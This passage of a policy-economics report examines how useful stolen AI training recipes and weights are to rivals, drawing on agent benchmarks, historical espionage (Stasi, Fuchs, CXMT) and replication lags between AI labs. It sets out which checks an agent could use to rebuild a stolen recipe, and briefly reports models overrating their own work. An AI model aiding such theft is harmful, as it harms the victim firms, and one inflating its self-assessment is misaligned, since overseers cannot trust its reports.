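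Proving that a company used a rival's secrets would be hard even with a full trial. Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm that has followed the case, points out that outsiders can't trace a particular file to a particular ability of a finished model, and that developers can't fully explain their own models. Both companies also release new capabilities constantly, so a sudden improvement is poor evidence of theft. The lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that departing staff rarely bring useful secrets with them.

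An earlier dispute over self-driving cars gives a rare indication of how quickly a rival can use stolen code. WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying its source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving, which WeRide's expert considered impossible without the code. He also noticed that AllRide had mounted its radar on the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did and most competitors didn't, and that the code was useful only with the radar there. In 2019 the court found this sufficient for a preliminary injunction, which requires less proof than a verdict. If the expert was right, people who already knew the code could use it within about ten weeks. Ding had more documents but almost no staff, and had produced little besides presentations.

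### AI agents as staff

An AI agent is a model with added software that lets it carry out a long task by itself. A rival could use agents to read stolen files, rewrite the code for its own chips and test it. Researchers have measured how well agents do similar work by asking them to reproduce published papers.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, gave AI agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to reproduce the results without seeing the authors' code. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best agent in the main test, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 per cent. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students and graduates reached 41 per cent after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27 per cent. The model was ahead for the first day because it wrote code quickly, but it then made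 little progress finding and fixing its mistakes.

Reproducing a paper's results is much easier with its code and data. *CORE-Bench* (2024), by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, asks agents to install a paper's software, run it and answer questions about the output. The best agent initially managed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95 per cent with Anthropic's programming agent. A thief who steals a working code base is in a situation closer to *CORE-Bench* than to *PaperBench*, which better matches a thief who hears a technique described.

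Models have improved greatly since these tests, so the 2025 scores are no guide to what agents can do now. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which its staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks from their own jobs. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks the models tended to recycle known ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss which findings mattered. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

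An AI agent's tendency to recycle known ideas doesn't hinder a thief, who wants to copy something that already works. Its tendency to settle for a first attempt is more harmful, because a faulty copy of a training recipe may run for weeks before anyone notices. A model that prefers its own work also reviews it poorly, so the thief still needs a person who can spot the faults. Epoch AI's tasks are mainly research and analysis, though, so the results may understate how well agents do at engineering.

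### Where an agent can check its own work

In 2026 AI agents proved very good at helping hobbyists rebuild the source code of commercial video games, a kind of copying that had previously taken volunteer teams years. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) that the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced its closure on October 15 because AI had ruined the community side of the work.

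A developer produces a finished game by running its source code through a compiler, a program that turns the code into instructions for a processor. To recover the source code, an AI agent drafts code for one small part of the game, compiles it and compares the result with the original instructions. A mismatch shows that the draft is wrong, and often where. The agent can repeat this thousands of times without anyone judging its work, so it doesn't have to settle for a first attempt. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes the agents' success to this automatic check.

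A training recipe offers checks of this quality for some of its parts, if the thief has stolen the right things to compare with:

| Part of the recipe | What an agent can compare its version with | Quality of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the network | The stolen weights, which should predict text well when loaded into it | Nearly exact, and takes minutes |
| Data filters | Samples of the victim's text before and after filtering | Good, and cheap |
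| Training software | Two saved copies of the victim's model from different points in its training | Approximate, and needs many chips |
| Reinforcement-learning scoring programs | Records of answers that the victim's programs have scored | Good for the tasks in the records |
| The finished model | The victim's published test scores | Late, and doesn't locate an error |
| The next model | Nothing | None |

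The third check is to train the earlier saved copy on the same data with the rebuilt software and see whether the result is close to the later copy. The match will never be exact because chips differ slightly in their arithmetic, and a short stretch of training may miss a fault that develops slowly.

Most of these checks need more than the recipe, so a thief who also has the weights can reproduce the recipe more reliably than one who has the recipe alone. Having both helps an AI agent more than it helps an experienced engineer. The checks confirm only that the copy matches the original. If a thief has to change the recipe because its chips have slower connections or its data are different, the copy should no longer match, and someone has to judge whether the new version is good.

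### Putting a stolen model to work

A thief can use a stolen model to do this research work. Many rivals won't need to steal one, because they can rent a capable model or download an open-weight one. Stealing makes sense when rivals can't get the best models any other way. In April 2026 testimony, Lohn gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company was then withholding from general use, so China could find out what it was capable of only by stealing it.

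In the knowledge equation, a capable agent lowers β, the difficulty of learning, because it can explain unfamiliar code and do part of the rewriting. The illustrative formula gives a sense of who would benefit. The table shows what each thief gets from 500 units of stolen research as agents reduce the difficulty from its original level of 100:

| Difficulty of learning (β) | Thief with M = 100 | Thief with M = 5 | Ratio |
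|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no agents) | 250 | 24 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 333 | 45 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 455 | 167 | 2.7 |

Agents narrow the gap, and might even let a firm that had suffered lockout return to the field. But the calculation assumes that agents help both thieves equally. If agents still need someone to reject their bad first attempts, they help the stronger thief more, and the gap closes more slowly than the table shows. The calculation becomes more realistic as models improve and need less supervision.

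In the stolen pipeline example, the company took 22 weeks to reproduce the pipeline, but the test and training runs would keep its 2,000 chips fully busy for only about six. People spent the rest of the time reading and rewriting code, preparing runs and interpreting results. If agents did all that work instantly, the company would finish in about six weeks, well under the 4.4 months by which the quick follower usually trails the frontier. The theft would then be worth exploiting even after the victim had released its model.

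Running the agents would cost far less than the $4.1 million for the test and training runs. A hundred agents, each writing 138 tokens a second nonstop for six weeks, would produce about 50 billion tokens. That would cost about $156,000 at twenty times the best price that Shan and colleagues estimated for V4-Pro. The true cost could be several times higher, because agents constantly reread their files and a stronger model would cost more per token.

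AI agents can't supply the chips for those runs. A criminal group with one eight-chip server would need 29 years to supply the same chip-hours, however good its stolen model was. Agents could reduce the chip-hours needed by writing faster code or choosing experiments better, but choosing experiments better depends on the judgement that Epoch AI found lacking.

The victim has the same model, or a better one, and probably more chips. If agents doubled both the frontier's growth rate g and the follower's catch-up rate Φ, the quick follower's lag would fall from 4.4 months to 2.2, but the frontier would still be 1.5 times as advanced as the follower. A rival gains ground only if agents help it more than they help the victim, which could happen because more automatic checks are available for copying than for original research.

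### Know-how that turns into files

Agents also change what a hacker can steal. Lohn warned that they turn staff experience into files that can be copied, since companies write more down to give agents the information they need to work well. Lohn also described "memory palaces", open-source systems that record every conversation a person has with an AI and sort the recordings into digital "rooms". Some of those conversations cover subjects that people would previously have raised only with a spouse or a therapist, if at all. A spy could learn from the recordings and also use them to blackmail the person into becoming a source.

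An engineer at an AI developer might ask an agent to find out why a training run has become unstable. The transcript would record the symptoms, the fixes that failed and the one that worked. Teams also write instructions for their agents that explain how the code fits together and which mistakes to avoid. These transcripts and instructions contain the reasons and failures that finished code leaves out, and a thief's own agents could search them for answers to particular problems.

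Transcripts contain only the problems that came up while someone was working with an agent, and they leave out knowledge that people can't put into words, such as how Polanyi's cyclist keeps his balance. They do record what engineers did, such as when they stopped a run, and a reader with enough examples might learn some of the judgement behind those actions. Transcripts are also large. If a thousand engineers each exchanged a million tokens a day with agents, at about four bytes a token, a year of transcripts would take up roughly 1.5 terabytes, more than a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. A thief who wanted only one team's work would need a small fraction of that.

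Lohn offered no example of anyone stealing such records from an AI developer. The closest case is Ding's notes, since he collected by hand what agent systems now store automatically. A member of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting also removed the authors' names and folder details that the company's monitoring software relied on to flag sensitive files. Agent transcripts could cause the same problem, because they mix pieces of confidential documents into ordinary conversation. Developers could delete transcripts after a few weeks or keep each team's separate, but their own agents would then have less information to work with.

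## What past industrial and military espionage achieved

There is no public evidence of what a rival achieved with a stolen AI training recipe, so this section relies on older thefts of other technologies. The most detailed evidence concerns East Germany, whose spies catalogued what they stole. The catalogue survived the fall of the Berlin Wall, and *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compared it with the output of the country's industries.

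### The Stasi's catalogue

Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany relied increasingly on spying to keep up. By the end of 1988 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 260 full-time staff collecting scientific and technical intelligence. Their informants were mostly salaried engineers and scientists, often in the middle ranks of Western companies. Evaluators logged incoming material with the date, the source's code name and a list of keywords, then passed it to state companies and research institutes.

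East German companies often told the Stasi what to look for. Glitz and Meyersson describe how Wolfgang Biermann, head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena, applied in November 1986 for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered several over the next two years. The Stasi also ran a branch office inside the company. Engineers who knew the field chose the targets, which covered the first step in absorptive capacity, recognising what is valuable.

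The catalogue holds 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. To sort the items by industry, Glitz and Meyersson assigned the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 sectors, such as chemicals or machine building. An item with the keywords "optoelectronics" and "chemistry" counted for both electronics and chemicals. They could place 151,627 items and left out the rest, roughly a fifth.

They then looked at total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For each sector, they compared the items received over three years, relative to the sector's output, with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three years. They also allowed for each country's patent applications, the initial gap, and lasting differences between sectors.

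### What the spying was worth

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, expresses this as a gain of about 15 per cent and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Spread evenly over 1970 to 1989, the 15 per cent gain comes to about 0.7 per cent a year.

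Relatively few high-quality items produced most of this gain. Half of the informants delivered four items or fewer over their careers, while the most prolific, a source at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344. A thief who could recognize the valuable items could therefore have had most of the benefit from a small part of what was stolen. The same may be true of training recipes, since much of the measured progress came from Chinchilla and the transformer.

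In Glitz and Meyersson's main analysis, one extra item per million euros of output was associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in the productivity gap over the following three years. They recalculated productivity in twenty ways, and the estimate stayed between 4.2 and 5.4 per cent.

The spying may not have caused all of this benefit. If a West German industry was inventing quickly, there was more to steal, but the productivity gap was also widening, which would hide some of the benefit. If the Stasi sent its spies to industries that East Germany already expected to improve, the benefit would look too large. Glitz and Meyersson tried to address both problems by using two sources of variation that the Stasi didn't plan. One was the flow of information that informants already active in 1970 would have produced had they stayed in the same fields. The other was the loss of productive informants,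 who might retire, lose their jobs or come close to exposure.

Both methods gave larger estimates, of about 7 and 12 per cent. But with only 16 sectors, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero in the most cautious test used, although the main estimate is. The result for output per worker is also weaker than that for productivity. Computers and electronics supplied by far the most items, and leaving that sector out cuts the estimate over five-year periods from 3.4 per cent to 0.8. The spying almost certainly helped, but 13.3 per cent is the middle of a wide range.

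The gains probably needed topping up. In the same analysis, more than half of any unusual productivity gap disappeared within three years, whether or not spying had caused it. At that rate an unusual gain would lose half its value in about two and a half years, much as the thief's advantage fades in the catch-up model. (Errors in the productivity figures make the fading look faster than it was.)

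### What it did to East German research

Stolen knowledge seems to have discouraged East Germany's own research, although in Cohen and Levinthal's model it can encourage a country's research. An extra stolen item per million euros of output was associated with about 0.14 fewer patent applications per million euros, compared with a sector average of 0.31.

Meyersson concluded that espionage is "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader, in remarks that the security news site OODA Loop reproduced. The historian Kristie Macrakis added that it served East Germany well early on, when engineers reverse-engineered the IBM 360 mainframe, but that it stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s. East German engineers presented a working one-megabit chip in 1988 but never mass-produced it.

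But fewer patents need not mean weaker engineers, because someone who spends a year copying a Western machine can learn a lot without producing anything new to patent. In *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, Hünermund and Hipp (2024) followed about 25,000 East German inventors into reunified Germany, where most of their old employers closed or changed hands. Inventors in fields that espionage had supplied with Western knowledge were more likely to find a new employer and continue patenting. They may have learned from the stolen material, but they may also have benefited from working in chemicals and electronics, which the state favoured in other ways. Hünermund and Hipp tried to rule out this second explanation by using the sudden loss of informants, as Glitz and Meyersson had.

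### Larger gains near the frontier

Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage brought larger gains in sectors closer to the West German frontier. This looks like an effect of absorptive capacity, since researchers in a sector nearly level with its rival should understand more of the stolen information. The result doesn't prove this, though, because distance from the frontier measures productivity, and a sector can be productive for reasons other than the skill of its researchers.

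The averages for individual sectors give more reason for doubt:

| Sector | East German productivity as a share of West German | East German patent applications per €1 million of output | Stolen items per €1 million of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coking and petroleum | 81% | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Mining | 78% | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Food and tobacco | 67% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Machine building | 26% | 0.47 | 0.5 |
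| Chemicals | 13% | 0.93 | 2.2 |
| Computers and electronics | 12% | 1.68 | 5.3 |

The productivity shares are rough because they depend on assumptions about each sector's capital, but the sectors nearest the frontier were mostly ones that patented little. If absorptive capacity comes from a firm's own research, as Cohen and Levinthal argued, petroleum and mining should have had less of it than electronics. They also received few stolen items, so each one may have been worth more because the most useful items came first. A petroleum plant with decent equipment may also have found it easier to adopt a new process than an electronics factory short of precision machines.

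In the 2017 version of their study, Glitz and Meyersson wrote only that their analysis "touch[es] upon" absorptive capacity. A direct test would need to measure each sector's skills, for example by counting the engineers who had already built something similar.

### When the victim loses more than the thief gains

A victim's losses do not reliably show how much the thief gained. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American companies, and China was the beneficiary in 80 per cent of the cases. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 per cent within five years. Companies saw no such fall when the thieves failed to get the information out, which suggests that the theft itself did the harm.

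American exports in the affected industries also fell by about 40 per cent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained market share as a result. They infer that Chinese firms couldn't capture the full advantage abroad. Either poor absorptive capacity or a focus on selling at home could explain this, since trade figures leave out domestic sales. The comparison between industries is also less reliable than the one between companies, because Chinese exports rose even in industries where the spying had failed.

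### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so much more complex that copying the leader's designs now saves a rising country little time or money. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that such a country can catch up cheaply by imitation, which Gilli and Gilli think was once roughly true. Globalisation and better communications make information easier to get, but in their view the added complexity outweighs this.

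The first case is the naval race between Britain and Germany from 1890 to 1915. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with an unprecedented number of heavy guns. Germany commissioned a comparable ship three years later and went on to challenge British superiority. German industry already made good steel, guns and engines, so its shipyards needed few new capabilities.

In the second case, China tried to match American stealth fighters, with more help from espionage than Germany had. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers who stole data on American military aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35. China's J-20 first flew in 2011 and entered service in 2017, more than a decade after the F-22, and its early versions used Russian engines. Drawings give the shape of a turbine blade, but casting one that survives extreme heat takes years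 of practice with the alloys and furnaces. The aircraft's parts also have to work together, and Gilli and Gilli count more than five million lines of software in the F-35, compared with about a thousand in a fighter of the late 1950s.

Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) responded to the article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal, and Gilli and Gilli replied in the same exchange. The choice of cases is open to dispute. A stealth fighter is among the hardest things any country makes, so difficulty in copying one doesn't show that China would struggle as much with missiles or drones. Comparing only the finished aircraft also leaves out what China learned while developing its own. Chinese engineers had fitted the J-20 with a domestic engine by 2021, and a country that takes fifteen years to copy a design may still become able to produce the next one. However, a rival that arrives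 late with an inferior aircraft has not eroded its opponent's lead, which was the subject of the article.

In *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research*, Cheung (2014) applied the concept of absorptive capacity to the same industry and reached a more favourable view of imitation. China's official strategy has four steps: introduce foreign technology, digest it, absorb it and "re-innovate". To support the second step, China had centres that analysed and distributed technical information. A 2006 assessment that Cheung cites put their number at about 400, with some 50,000 staff. Most of the information they analysed was public.

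Cheung thinks espionage did little for China's weapons until the early 1990s, when the Soviet collapse gave China access to factories and engineers as well as documents. Foreign technology and imitation then helped important parts of the defence industry catch up by one or two generations. The main obstacle was production, the last step, because China lacked advanced precision manufacturing. Gilli and Gilli agree with Cheung that copying stalls at production, and differ mainly on how much a country gains before then.

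### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union was able to use the most famous stolen weapon design, that of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy on August 29, 1949.

Soviet scientists were already strong in nuclear physics. Two of them had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, and others had calculated the conditions for a chain reaction before the war reached the Soviet Union. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, read intelligence reports from 1943 and sent back lists of questions for the spies. He and his colleagues repeated the measurements and calculations they received, partly because they feared that the material was a deception.

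Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet atomic programme are fairly close. The historian David Holloway put it at one to two years in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), and a US congressional committee said in 1951 that it was at least 18 months. Both figures are judgements, because nobody can observe how long the project would have taken without Fuchs.

The time saved was limited because the design was only part of the work. The project also needed uranium, a reactor to turn it into plutonium, and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. In 1945 Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov later said this had saved about a year. On these figures, the captured uranium saved almost as much time as the description of the bomb.

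By 1949 Soviet scientists were developing a better bomb of their own, but they tested a copy of the stolen American design first because it was known to work and failure could have been fatal for them. Their own bomb, tested in 1951, weighed about half as much and was roughly twice as powerful. For a country with this much expertise, the theft mainly reduced the risk of the first attempt.

### Samsung's memory process at CXMT

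A manufacturing process resembles an AI training recipe more than a bomb does, because most of its value is in hundreds of settings that have to work together. South Korean prosecutors have described the theft of such a process from Samsung to benefit ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers.

CXMT was a new company when it began hiring Samsung staff in 2016. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager named Kim to seven years in prison for leaking Samsung's 18-nanometre process to CXMT. In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten more people, including a former Samsung executive, and said one researcher had copied hundreds of process steps into a notebook by hand before leaving. Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (more than a billion dollars) developing the technology.

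CXMT needed more than the notes to make the chips. According to the prosecutors, its engineers checked the information against Samsung's own chips, ran production tests and adjusted the steps to suit their machines. In 2023 the company began mass production of what the prosecutors called China's first 10-nanometre-class DRAM. The prosecutors estimated that Samsung lost 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone.

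CXMT took about seven years to get from the notes on Samsung's process to mass production, longer than Samsung had needed to develop the process. But CXMT was also building a company and its factories in that time, with money from the city of Hefei. It had acquired documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German chipmaker, and some of its engineers had run the process at Samsung. The prosecutors' account doesn't separate the value of the notes from the value of the engineers, and prosecutors have reason to make a theft look decisive. The case does show that a newcomer can absorb a very difficult process if it hires the experts, has long-term funding and can keep testing for years.

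### How far the comparison with AI holds

A thief can copy stolen weights a thousand times for almost nothing, and the copies perform exactly as well as the original. None of the stolen weapons and processes was like this. Spies who obtained a complete jet fighter, for example, would have had one aircraft and would have needed to build a factory to get a second. The closest precedent is probably the theft of silkworm eggs, which Glitz and Meyersson mention. In the sixth century two monks smuggled the eggs out of China, and silk factories soon appeared around the eastern Mediterranean. Silkworms reproduce by themselves, so nobody had to work out how to make one, though the growers still needed mulberry leaves to feed them, as a thief needs chips to run stolen weights. We can therefore infer little about stolen weights from Gilli and Gilli's argument.

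A training recipe is more like a blueprint, and a thief who steals one faces obstacles like those in the earlier cases. The thief still needs chips, as the Soviets still needed uranium, because documents can't replace either. Adjusting the recipe to different chips resembles CXMT's work on its own machines. The recipe also leaves out the engineers' tacit knowledge, just as Fuchs's notes left out what had never been written down.

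But the obstacles are lower in AI. Code is easier to copy than a turbine blade, which depends on the furnace and the people who run it. AI experiments are also much faster. The J-20 took six years to go from first flight to service, and each change to an aircraft may need new parts and more flights, whereas the company in the earlier pipeline example could run 60 small tests in four weeks. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is also far smaller than the F-35's software, so fewer parts can interfere with each other.

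Faster experiments also help the victim, and they shorten the time a stolen recipe stays useful. Germany could take three years to answer the Dreadnought because the design was still current when the German ships were ready. CXMT could sell memory made with a seven-year-old process because phones and computers use several generations of memory at once. In AI, a seven-year-old recipe would be the one for GPT-2, which is now very cheap to match.

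## How fast AI developers have reproduced each other's methods

Skilled AI developers have often reproduced a rival's method without stealing anything. The public dates of these cases show how long a capable team needs to build its own model from a rival's idea, or just from the news that something works. A thief with equally skilled staff should need no longer, because it would also have the victim's files.

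### From o1 to R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first "reasoning" model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The company said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't publish the method. It also hid most of the model's reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and o1 solved 79.2 per cent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and o1 scored 75.7 per cent.

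DeepSeek's engineers made R1 by training their V3 base model on problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and training rewarded those that scored better than the group's average. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, on 512 H800 chips. Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek may have had help from American models, since US agencies say V3 learned from those models' outputs.

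The 130 days are counted from o1's release, but OpenAI had the method long before that. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that the project behind o1 existed by November 2023. Counting from then, DeepSeek was 14 months behind. Someone who stole the method in late 2023 could have started on it ten months before the public learned that it worked, whereas stealing it after the release would have saved at most about four months.

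The release helped competitors even though it explained little. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because other laboratories put far more effort into an idea once they know that someone has made it work. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement.

Rebuilding a technique may take much less time than getting its full benefit. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning produced its gains later at Anthropic. If so, one of the most capable AI companies took about a year to get the full benefit of a method it had supposedly copied in two weeks. Others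 attribute Anthropic's acceleration to the AI agents that now help its researchers, and the data on model releases are too sparse to settle the question.

### Rebuilding R1 from its paper

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on the method, but kept back the training data and the training code. Several groups tried to fill the gap. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, announced Open-R1 eight days after R1's release and set about rebuilding the missing data and code in public. Smaller teams tested whether the reinforcement-learning step worked at all:

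| Project | Date in 2025 | People credited | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero (Berkeley) | January 24 | 6 | Models of up to 3 billion parameters, less than $30 of compute | Model learned to check its own attempts at number puzzles |
| SimpleRL (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) | January 25 | 7 | 7 billion parameters, 8,000 training problems | 33% on AIME |
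| DeepScaleR (Berkeley) | February 10 | About 12 | A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, about $4,500 of compute | 43% on AIME, up from 29% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun and Tsinghua University) | February | 6 | 32 billion parameters | 48% on AIME |
| DAPO (ByteDance and Tsinghua University) | March | More than 30 | 32 billion parameters | 50% on AIME |

The last two projects allow the fairest comparison, because DeepSeek had run its own method on the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model and reported 47 per cent on AIME. Both groups matched that score within two months, with fewer training steps. The differences in score are tiny, since the AIME set has 30 problems and three percentage points is about one problem.

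ByteDance's DAPO team also recorded what DeepSeek's paper had left out. Its first implementation of DeepSeek's algorithm reached only 30 per cent. The team then made five changes, each of which added between 1 and 8 points. For example, it ignored answers that ran into the length limit and gave every token equal weight regardless of the answer's length. Each change is short enough to explain in a conversation. The team had to find them by experiment, but a thief with DeepSeek's code would probably have found the equivalent fixes in it.

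No group on this list rebuilt R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. They all started from someone else's base model and so skipped pretraining, the most expensive stage. The projects are therefore good evidence of how fast a compact idea spreads, but little evidence of how fast developers can reproduce an entire training recipe.

Training a model on R1's answers worked much better than rebuilding R1's method. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples that R1 had written, or around 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI lists the resulting model's AIME score as 72.6 per cent. A developer that only wanted a good small model had little reason to learn the method.

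### GPT-3, where the method was public

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3's architecture, its data mixture and many of its settings. The 175-billion-parameter model was an enlarged version of a design OpenAI had already published. Even so, other developers took longer to match GPT-3 than DeepSeek later took to match o1.

DeepMind was the quickest to follow GPT-3. It trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020 but didn't announce it until a year later. In 2021, Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel announced models with more parameters than GPT-3's 175 billion. Outsiders could not download a model of GPT-3's size until May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B. In July, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face released BLOOM.

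Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) is a set of case studies of GPT-3 and similar models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle to reproducing such models, followed by a shortage of machine-learning and engineering expertise. Developers were helped by publicity about what GPT-3 could do, sponsors who paid for chips, and free software for training large models.

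BLOOM's researchers could train it because the French state gave them the use of 384 chips on a public supercomputer for three and a half months. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that had set out to reproduce GPT-3, didn't have a comparable sponsor and got only as far as a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022.

Meta struggled to match GPT-3 with OPT-175B. It trained the model on 992 chips over about two months, and its engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. The finished model did worse than GPT-3 on average when given a few examples of a task. Meta had the GPT-3 paper, money, excellent staff and plenty of chips, but it lacked the practical experience that OpenAI's engineers had gained.

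Competitors reproduced o1 much sooner than GPT-3, even though OpenAI had explained GPT-3 and kept o1's method secret. The main reason is probably that a developer with a strong base model could add reasoning with a final stage of training that cost a few hundred thousand dollars, while GPT-3 required a cluster that few organisations had and software to keep it running. By 2024 many more developers had experience training models at that scale. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, they had built up the prior related knowledge that o1's method depended on.

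In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but gave only a broad outline of its design. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months with its own system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. The academics used roughly half as much training compute, so some of the difference may come from that rather than from anything they failed to work out.

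### Current lags

Reproductions of single methods are rare enough to follow one by one. For a broader view, analysts measure how long followers take to reach a score that a leading model has already achieved:

| Follower | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months |
| Best open-weight models behind closed ones, average since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
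| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) at release, November 4, 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) at release, December 1, 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 175 days |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the leading model on the index has been American since 2023, and the Chinese lag has varied between 4 and 14 months. This range covers models released up to late 2025. A more recent figure for the lag of open-weight models is four months. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

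The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models of half a year earlier. A follower can therefore be close on average but further behind at a task that matters a great deal to governments.

The last two rows are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares each open model's release date with the first day a closed model had reached the same score. These lags are the shortest for each model, because they grow after release until a better open model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared since its release. An average over time, such as Epoch AI's, includes these waits between releases. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier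 with models they kept private, as OpenAI did before o1.

If the frontier improves threefold a year, the lag formula from the Nelson-Phelps model implies a catch-up rate of about 1.1 times the frontier's growth rate for a seven-month lag and about 2.3 times for a four-month lag. Neither rate is a measure of absorptive capacity, because a lag has many causes.

### What a lag mixes together

The time between two releases can be a misleading measure of how fast one developer reproduced another's methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Epoch AI allows three months for training a new model, so Moonshot must have either started before Fable 5.1 came out or improved an existing model, such as its own K3, with further training. Either way, most of its progress can't have come from studying Fable 5.1.

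AI developers probably discovered some of each other's methods independently. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft. DeepSeek's own inventions, such as the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1, have spread to other countries. Methods also spread through published research and through researchers who change jobs.

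Learning from rivals' outputs also shortens the lag. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites estimates in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax extracted 150 to 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. If the three companies took equal shares, each would have 8 to 21 times as much data as DeepSeek's R1 received in supervised fine-tuning. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was extracting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

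Nobody knows how much distillation contributes to the short lag. The think tank's analysts point out that a clean test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. This could equally be because programming and science are easier to distill or because Chinese companies used their limited chips on the skills that customers pay for. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers follow so quickly.

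A follower's lag can understate how well it understands the leader's methods if it has less compute. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower that is four months behind with a tenth of the chips may understand the leader's methods very well and lack only hardware.

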